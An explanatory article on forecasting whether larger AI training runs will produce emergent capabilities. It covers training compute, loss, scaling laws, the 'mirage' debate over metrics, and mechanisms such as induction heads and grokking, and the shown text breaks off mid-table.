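# Forecasting whether larger AI training runs on new hardware will produce new emergent capabilities

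## How training scale is measured and what emergence means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers have improved these models partly by making them bigger, training them on more text, and using more and faster chips. Most abilities have grown gradually, but a few appeared suddenly, after smaller models of the same kind had shown almost no sign of them. People who plan a larger training run, or who must prepare for what it produces, want to know beforehand whether another such ability is coming, especially one like breaking into computer systems. Forecasting this requires a measure of the run's size and a definition of "emergent" precise enough that the forecast could turn out wrong.

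### From text to a trained model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turned 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

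Pretraining sets the parameters, which start out random. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The training program takes a stretch of text and has the model compute, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It then scores how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Many tasks can be framed as predicting the next token. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2022) gives translation as an example. To plausibly continue a sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", a model has to translate the term.

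Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually begins with fine-tuning on worked examples and goes on to reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for successful outputs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the whole sequence on a small scale with chess. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible play, and then used RL to train them on puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move in a model's solution was correct and 0 otherwise. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that commercial models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during the RL stage.

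### Counting the computation

The standard measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that the chips perform. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 FLOP, one to multiply by the parameter and one to add the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4 more.

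GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need about ten years to perform that many.

The formula omits some computation, mainly attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts attention at typically under 10% of the total for the models it covers. The share grows with the length of text a model handles at once, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for scaling methods, keeps the factor of 6 but adds attention. Researchers also disagree about whether N should include the parameters that encode the vocabulary. The choice matters little for large models but can bias estimates for small ones, and *Distillation Scaling Laws*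 (2025) names it as a main reason why different teams have fitted different scaling laws. RL needs a separate count because the model must generate attempts, at roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, before it can learn from them.

Compute is a better measure of training scale than parameters alone. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its earlier model Gopher but used similar compute, so by the formula it trained on about four times as many tokens. Both used more compute than GPT-3, and all three runs are small by current standards. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that draws on Kaplan's article and a later clarification, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. That limit is roughly 300 times GPT-3's total, and the strongest models may have exceeded it.

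### What the loss measures

Compute measures how much calculation goes into training a model, while the most common measure of the result of pretraining is the loss. For example, given the first four words of the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", a model might give "whistle" a probability of 0.40, "boil" 0.35 and "steam" 0.10, and spread the rest over the remaining vocabulary. The next word is "whistle", so the loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of 0.40, about 0.92. A weaker model that gave "whistle" a probability of only 0.10 would have a loss of 2.30, and a model that gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

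Pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over a large body of text that the model has not seen. Some authors use perplexity instead, which is the same information without the logarithm. For example, a loss of 0.92 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5, as though the model were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Greene uses logarithms to base 2, which give the loss in bits, and points out that the loss is then the space needed to store the text with the model's help, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and treats this compression as the source of a model's intelligence, which the other training methods mostly harness.

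Loss is a seriously incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it changes with the tokenizer and the data, so figures from different developers are not directly comparable. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything a model gains in post-training. By Mowshowitz's reading of figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although almost three years separate them. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. The comparison calls for some caution because OpenAI changed tokenizers between the two models and tested on a small body of text. Still, a forecaster relying only on loss would have expected GPT-5.2 to improve very little on GPT-4.

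Loss is still very useful because it falls in a regular way as training grows. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss (or sometimes a test score) to model size, data or compute. Each time a developer multiplies the scale of training by a given factor, the loss falls by about the same percentage. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters, given enough data, cut the loss by about 5%, and some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Parameters and data must grow together, or the scarcer of the two limits how far the loss falls. The loss can never reach zero, because the next word a person writes is not fully predictable.

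### What counts as emergent

In the best-known definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They infer that extrapolating from smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability. In the typical graph they describe, scores stay near chance until training reaches some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance.

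This combines three ideas: the ability was absent before, it arrived abruptly, and the trend did not predict it. The definition's wording includes only the first. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with professional basketball players, who can do many things on a court that they could not do at age five. Those abilities fit the bare definition, but nobody would call them emergent, because they came from small improvements over the years. Wei and colleagues also apply the definition more narrowly than it is worded. They mention that GPT-3 set a record on a question-answering benchmark, but add that such gains are not necessarily emergent, since the curves were smooth and predictable.

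A result can fit one of these ideas without fitting another. The invented scores below are for four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. The forecaster predicts the largest model's score before anyone trains it.

| Case | Scores, smallest to largest model | Forecast for the largest | Absent at first | Abrupt | Unpredicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth from nothing | 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% | 30% | yes | no | no |
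| A jump seen coming | 20%, 21%, 22%, 70% | 70% | no | yes | no |
| Growth that beats the forecast | 20%, 27%, 34%, 50% | 41% | no | no | yes |
| Emergence in the full sense | 0%, 0%, 1%, 60% | 2% | yes | yes | yes |

In practice, an ability can improve abruptly without being new. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of Google models that wrote short programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase. Progress can also surprise forecasters. CSET notes that researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but this doesn't establish whether any of the models' abilities were new.

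There is little doubt that three-digit addition, the most cited example, has two of the properties. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got such sums right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the full model. Whether anyone could have predicted this jump is disputed. Researchers at Stanford derived it from the accuracy on individual digits, which had been rising smoothly, but only after the jump was known.

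The dispute shows that whether an ability counts as "unpredicted" always depends on the method of prediction. Wei and colleagues claim only that simple extrapolation of the scores fails, so other evidence might still help forecast emergent abilities. In six of their own emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat, though this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. For forecasting, a workable definition of an emergent capability is an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted. Such abilities often appear abruptly, but the definition does not require it.

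"Emergent" also has an older meaning that still causes confusion. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it belongs to the whole and is hard to foresee from the parts. CSET's examples include the behaviour of an ant colony and the prices in a market. A car is different, because each part does roughly what its designers intended. Neural networks are much more like the colony. Programmers write the learning algorithm, but nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees, and a new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", a phrase CSET borrows. In this sense every ability of every language model is emergent, including the abilities of the smallest models and those that improved as predicted. The older sense explains why developers have to test their models to find out what they can do, but it doesn't help forecasters, because it does not distinguish the abilities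 a larger run will add from those earlier models already had.

### Smooth loss, surprising abilities

Ganguli and colleagues call it paradoxical that loss improves regularly enough for developers to plan large investments around it, while particular abilities appear without warning. They compare this to the weather, where a season's average is far easier to predict than any single day.

Average loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability jumps, because the ability may affect very few tokens. Suppose that one token in a million in the text used to measure loss is the answer to a three-digit sum. If a model went from failing at such sums to getting them all right, and its loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.000005. That would be too small to notice in the loss curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,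 2026) estimates that loss on OpenAI's own test text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. This arithmetic does not explain why an ability would jump instead of improving as gradually as the average, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when or why this happens.

Four years later the gap had not closed. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Human forecasters have sometimes done well, and CSET notes that the predictions researchers made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate than those of 2021. But those researchers were predicting scores by a given date, not which capabilities would appear at a given loss.

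Forecasting a particular run means linking its training scale to its capabilities through a chain of estimates, starting with the hardware. Ten thousand accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI training), each sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecaster estimates how the developer will divide that compute between parameters and tokens, then uses a scaling law to predict the loss. The next step is to predict a score on some test of the ability in question from that loss. Surprises arise at this step, and the forecaster must also account for post-training. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could predict performance after a given amount of RL quite well from the pretraining loss, and a language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern. This is encouraging, though their largest models had only one billion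 parameters. Finally, the forecaster uses the predicted score to estimate the probability that the finished model will clear a bar fixed in advance, such as solving half of a set of tasks, allowing for the errors in every earlier estimate.

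## Sudden jumps on record and how the choice of measure changes them

A forecaster first has to choose an ability and a way of scoring it. The scoring rule can determine whether progress looks sudden. Researchers have scored the same set of model outputs in two ways and found a sudden jump under one rule and steady progress under the other. This finding came out of a debate over models from 2020 to 2023. Those models give clearer evidence about the effect of scale than later ones do, because the models behind the 2026 jumps in hacking and mathematics differed from their predecessors in post-training as well as in scale.

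### The early record

Wei and colleagues gathered cases in which the smaller models in a family did no better than guessing and a larger one did much better. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question and the model continues the pattern with no further training. The table gives some of their cases. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%, and Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

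| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from chain-of-thought prompts on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of all subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
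| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The chain-of-thought row covers a technique in which a model is prompted to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Below about 10^23 FLOP, this did not beat ordinary prompting.

These figures are less exact than they look. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a nearly fourteenfold gap in compute, so its MMLU entry shows only that the ability appeared somewhere in that range. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla were 66-fold apart in compute. With gaps that wide, even a gradual rise looks like a sudden jump between neighbouring points.

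The amount of training compute at which an ability appears also differs between model families. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to start doing the same simple arithmetic. On 14 other tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, although both had more parameters and used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages, may explain this. A threshold in FLOP therefore applies to a particular way of training models, and it will probably differ for another developer's models.

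The Word in Context benchmark shows how easily people misread a flat curve. No version of GPT-3 beat chance on it when shown a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design and proposed training one that reads text in both directions. Google made no such change in PaLM, which failed at 62 billion parameters but succeeded at 540 billion.

*137 emergent abilities of large language models* (Jason Wei, 2022) lists the sudden jumps Wei could find. The total depends heavily on how abilities are divided up. Fifty-one of the 137 are single MMLU subjects, such as marketing and virology, and 44 of those appeared together between the two Chinchilla versions. Twelve more are prompting or training techniques. The largest group, 67 tasks, comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers.

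### Measuring abruptness

BIG-bench's organisers wanted something better than judging curves by eye, and gave each task two scores. Linearity is high when performance rises steadily with scale. Breakthroughness is high when most of the rise comes in one step:

B = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one, and B is negative if the best-scoring model is smaller than the worst-scoring one. A single huge step barely affects the median step, so one jump among small changes gives a large B. Four models that score 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% have a B of 3. For scores of 0%, 0%, 1% and 60%, the median step is one point and B is 60. Scores of 20%, 21%, 22% and 70% give a B of 50 whether or not anyone predicted the jump, because B measures only abruptness. B is also fragile, because if the first three models all scored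 exactly 0% and the fourth scored higher, the median step would be zero and B would be infinite.

Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand, and admit that deciding which scores count as "near-random" is a matter of judgement. They found no type of task on which performance reliably jumped. Arithmetic and mathematics, which supplied the famous early examples, had a relatively low share of emergent tasks. Knowing a task's type therefore gives a forecasting team little help.

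*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the organisers also saw the abrupt leaps disappear when they switched to measures that give partial credit. This observation became the centre of the dispute.

### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a full argument on that observation. They start from scaling laws. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. Then p, the probability that the model gives to the right token, rises smoothly too. Now suppose the test gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right. If the model's errors are independent of each other, that happens with probability

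accuracy = p^L

For a long answer, this stays near zero until p is close to 1. The table shows four imaginary models with a 30-token answer, about the length of a short line of reasoning, and a 3-token answer for comparison.

| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens out of 30 | 3-token answers fully right | 30-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 51% | 0.1% |
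| 0.90 | 3 | 73% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 86% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 97% | 74% |

The models make steadily fewer token errors from the first to the last, but when only perfect answers count, one model appears unable to do the task and another usually can.

The jump also looks sharper because test sets are small and developers train few large models. On a 100-question test, the weakest model in the table has an 88% chance of getting every question wrong, and its tester would then report zero ability. The tester would need about 2,400 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Because there are few large models, the graph has no points between the low scores and the high ones.

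Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and the curve became smooth. When they generated many more test questions, even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, more often than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L implies.

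They could not query the other model families, so they used the published BIG-bench results for those. At most five of the 39 measures used there ever showed possible emergence. More than 92% of the cases on Wei's list used one of two all-or-nothing measures, either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. That share would prove little if most tasks use those two measures anyway. Their test on LaMDA is more convincing, because it changed only the measure. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had jumped and rescored its outputs with the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

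Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A network that recognises handwritten digits gets gradually more accurate as it grows. When they gave it credit only for recognising every digit in a set, the ability appeared suddenly. They did the same with networks that compress and rebuild photographs, by counting only the rebuilt images whose error fell below a cutoff they chose.

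Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. In the paper, he and his two coauthors claim only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, and they allow that language models may still have others that are real. They also warn that some jumps would appear by chance, because BIG-bench's 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families make almost 90,000 combinations.

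### Why exact success still matters

In Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei disputed that the early reports were mistaken, because for abilities like arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. This seems right for most abilities that people want to forecast. For example, a password with 29 of its 30 characters correct does not work. Partial credit can also reward answers that are far off. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

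But Wei's reply and the mirage argument are compatible, because a model's usefulness can jump while its underlying skill improves gradually. A forecaster can use both facts by tracking the gradual improvement and estimating from it how often the model will get answers exactly right.

Converting per-token accuracy into whole-answer accuracy is harder than the table suggests. If a forecaster predicts that a model will get each token right with probability 0.95, and the true figure is anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97, the chance of a fully correct 30-token answer ranges from 11% to 40%. The assumption that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false, matters even more. A model that gets 95% of tokens right could give perfect answers 95% of the time if all its errors fall in one answer out of twenty, or never if it makes one or two errors in every answer.

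GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition also required a fast rise in p. If p^L is the right formula, the loss per token of the answer must have fallen by a factor of 11 between the two models, however long the answers were. (The logarithms of 0.08 and 0.80 are −2.53 and −0.22.) Kaplan and colleagues' rule of 5% per doubling gives a fall of only about 18% in the loss on ordinary text. The comparison is rough, since part of the loss on ordinary text can never go away, but it shows that exact scoring doesn't fully explain the jump, because GPT-3's handling of digits improved far faster than its prediction of text in general.

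A curve that is smooth in hindsight was not necessarily predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their measure after the large models existed. To forecast the jump, someone would have needed to choose edit distance or a similar measure beforehand, test enough small models on enough questions, and extrapolate correctly. One academic quoted in Nautilus concludes that, in this sense, the abilities are "still unpredictable".

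### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

The mirage argument cannot explain every jump if some tasks stay flat and then rise even under a smooth measure. Wei and colleagues offered early evidence of this, though it is weaker than it looks. They rescored three BIG-bench tasks in which models write out an answer, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE that give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and one form of ROUGE are not smooth either, because both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

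Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They also tested the three main models during training, about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored like a larger one trained briefly, as long as their losses matched.

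On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and maths word problems in English and Chinese), every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams with smooth measures, and the probability that the models assigned to the correct option showed the same threshold.

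The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at the task, just by spreading its probability more evenly across the options. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues found that before the threshold their models did no better than 0.75. Some of the smooth progress in LaMDA's Brier scores could also come from spreading probability more evenly. A smooth measure is useful to a forecaster only if it tracks the ability, and the simplest check is to work out what a model without the ability would score.

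Du and colleagues found, though, that scores past the threshold climbed gradually as the loss fell, rather than jumping. They identified the threshold from finished training runs, and their work gives no way to calculate it for an ability that no model has shown yet. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their tokenizer and text. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and others, who continued training an English-centred model on other languages, including Basque. One version was trained only on the new language, and another was also trained on some English. The two ended with almost the same loss on the new language, yet differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests.

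The same survey also reports contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who looked at thousands of openly available models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. However, pooling so many models can hide sudden jumps, because if each family jumps at a different size, the average over all of them will slope gently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that even a single training recipe can give a smooth curve with one random seed and an abrupt one with another.

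The mirage argument explains much of the early record of sudden jumps, especially on tasks where long answers had to match exactly. It does not explain why a model's probability of choosing the right option on an exam stays at 25% through much of its training and then starts to rise.

### Opposite trends behind a flat average

The flat stretch may be an average of two trends that cancel. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks, using a smooth score based on the probability of the right option. They sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, while performance on the easiest rose, fell, and then kept rising. The overall score hardly moved while one group improved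 and the other got worse, then rose sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions began its second rise.

To illustrate the effect, suppose four models of increasing size score 40%, 50%, 45% and 65% on the easy half of a test, and 20%, 10%, 15% and 35% on the hard half. Their totals are 30%, 30%, 30% and 50%. Someone who sees only the totals would conclude that there was no progress across the first three models.

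To explain why a larger model would do worse on a hard question, Wu and Lo point to an MMLU item that asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave it an average probability of only 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model that knows no physics guesses, one that knows some physics but overlooks the negation does worse than guessing, and only a better model gets it right. For the dip on easy questions, they suggest a form of overfitting that larger models outgrow, which is more speculative. Their easy questions are also not easy in the ordinary sense. One asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, and it may count as easy just because small models happened to lean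 towards the right option.

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, which uses only models from below the jump:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard, by the small models' scores.
2. Fit one curve to the easy group's scores against the logarithm of compute, and another to the hard group's. Wu and Lo use a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy group, which can rise, fall and rise again, and a second-degree one for the hard group, which can make a U.
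3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them, since the overall score lies between the two.
4. Convert the result into accuracy, with a straight line fitted to the small models.

This method predicted the rise on MMLU, arithmetic and a set of questions in Persian better than the usual approach of fitting an S-shaped curve to overall accuracy.

This result is promising, but it falls short of a backtest. Wu and Lo used the full curve to locate the jump, so they knew which models to leave out. They also chose polynomials to suit shapes they had already seen. A fifth-degree polynomial swings steeply up or down beyond the data it was fitted to, so a correct forecast of a steep rise is partly due to the choice of curve. Berti and colleagues add that the method may not carry over from multiple-choice tests to tasks where the model writes its own answer. Forecasters can already adopt the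 method's sorting of questions by difficulty, which is worth doing before they interpret a flat score as a lack of progress, because the groups may be moving in opposite directions.

### Writing a question that testers can score

"Will the next big training run produce an emergent hacking ability?" is a bad forecasting question, because two honest people could look at the same model and disagree about the answer. Here is a better one, with invented details:

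> Will the first model that developer X trains with at least 10^27 FLOP solve at least 50% of a fixed set of 400 unpublished hacking tasks by 31 December 2027? The model gets one attempt per task, with a command line and a two-hour limit. X's last model solved 2%, and a straight line through the scores of its last four models gives 6%.

The task set has to be named and fixed in advance, or people can argue afterwards about whether success on one kind of task counts. Similarly, the count of 137 emergent abilities depends on treating each MMLU subject as a separate ability. Testers should keep the result for every question so that they can sort the questions by difficulty later.

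Exact success is usually the right measure for the verdict, and a smoother measure is usually better for the forecast. A forecaster can record both. Schaeffer and colleagues advise anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing measure to use a large test set. With 400 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is tolerable. A test of that size is less adequate when success rates are very low, because a model that solves none of the 400 tasks could still have a true success rate of about 0.7%. Long before a jump, the forecaster may need to distinguish that rate from zero.

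The threshold should be a number, because "above chance" is open to interpretation. Wei and colleagues needed two people to agree on what it meant for each task. Choosing a number also requires the forecaster to say how much ability would matter. A model that does clearly better than guessing on a medical exam can still be useless to a doctor.

Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers may use, can change the result more than the training run does. In an extreme case listed by Wei and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write out their intermediate steps began to benefit on 8-digit addition at 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3, with ordinary prompts, needed more than 3,000 times that compute to handle sums of four or five digits. The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model solves a task on 4% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 87%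 chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. The answer to a forecasting question can therefore depend on the elicitation and number of attempts if the question doesn't specify them.

The last sentence of the example gives the earlier scores and the straight line so that the question covers emergence, not only whether the model will be good at hacking. Given that information, a score of 50% would count as emergent under the definition used here, because the ability was nearly absent before and the score is far above the extrapolation. The forecaster has to choose the method of extrapolation in advance, since someone who can pick it afterwards can make almost any result look expected or surprising.

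Finally, the question should name both a run and a date. If it names only a date, a smaller model with better data could settle it, as PaLM did on those 14 tasks, and the answer would be weak evidence about scale. The date is needed because developers delay and cancel runs, which might otherwise leave the question open forever. The forecaster should also state beforehand whether a cancelled run counts as a "no" or voids the question.

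## Why an ability can appear suddenly inside a model

Some jumps remain even under a smooth measure. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for them, and each implies a different forecast. If a jump depends on a part of the network that forms at an unpredictable moment, the best available forecast is a probability. If it happens because the model learns common skills first and has now reached a rarer one, a forecaster could in principle estimate the timing from how often the training text requires that skill. Nearly all the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

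### Attention patterns that form abruptly

Most language models are transformers, a design built around many attention heads. At each position in a text, a head gives every earlier token a weight, which sets how much information it takes from that token. Before training, a head spreads its weights almost evenly. Training can make it specialize, for example by always putting most of its weight on the previous token.

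The classic example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Captain" and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. It relies on another head that records which token came before each token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads form in a short window of training, just as the model gets better at learning from its context. The window did not match any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the researchers trained small models on different data.

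Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether such patterns cause sudden gains. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 saved checkpoints per training run. In one task, the model sees a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the missing one. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned the task, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied considerably between models that differed only in their seed. In the plotted runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, less than 1% of the training run. Because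 that probability is a smooth measure, the mirage argument does not explain the jump.

To find the cause, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the jump and replaced the weights of some of its attention heads with those from the first checkpoint after the jump, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the weights of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier model therefore had nearly everything it needed except attention to the right parts of the text. The same test worked for continuing a numbered list, repeating a word from earlier in the text, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

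Each of these tests used a single example, and the timing of the jump varied between examples of the same task. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would therefore show a more gradual rise. Success on one example also overstates the ability, since only seven of the ten largest models could copy every string the researchers tried.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial puzzles to see what makes a pattern hard to find. In one puzzle, each output depended on a few positions in the input. When the input had 8 positions, the models could learn any such pattern, but when it had 32, they learned almost none except the simplest within 10,000 steps. In another puzzle, with rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress until the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, after which they learned almost immediately. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads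 for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the text length, so doubling the length quadruples the time. This suggests that abilities that depend on finding a few relevant tokens in a long text are especially likely to appear late and suddenly.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to commercial models. Training the largest Pythia model in these experiments took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

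### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and learns the rule behind them only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They trained it on half of the possible equations and tested it on the rest. The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the test equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

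The delay depends heavily on the size of the training set. Power and colleagues trained a network on only 25–30% of the examples in a puzzle about reordering five objects, and found that removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to learn the rule by 40–50%. With larger training sets, most of the delay disappeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that did arithmetic. Grokking therefore depends on how a network is trained, and no particular model size triggers it.

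Most text appears only about once in the pretraining of large models, so they have less opportunity to memorise it before generalising. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found no general jump, but they reported that, within groups of related material, benchmark scores jumped after the loss on similar training text had levelled off. However, they had grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which guarantees a rise at about that time. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a lag for five points of English grammar in models of 35 million to 130 million parameters. Accuracy rose first on the test items that the training text covered better.

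Grokking shows that a model whose score is flat partway through training may still succeed later, even if its training loss has stopped improving. But grokking is only weak evidence that a commercial model will suddenly gain an ability late in pretraining.

### Chance between training runs

In Baherwani and colleagues' smaller models, the random seed could determine whether a model learned a task at all. Zhao and colleagues studied this with far more runs, training small transformers with 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the share scoring above 20% rose fairly steadily, while the most common score jumped from low to high.

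The invented example below shows how this can look like a threshold. Each model is ten times the size of the one before, and it scores 80% if it learns the task and 2% if it doesn't.

| Model | Share of seeds that learn the task | Average score over many seeds | Scores a developer might see from one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 2% |
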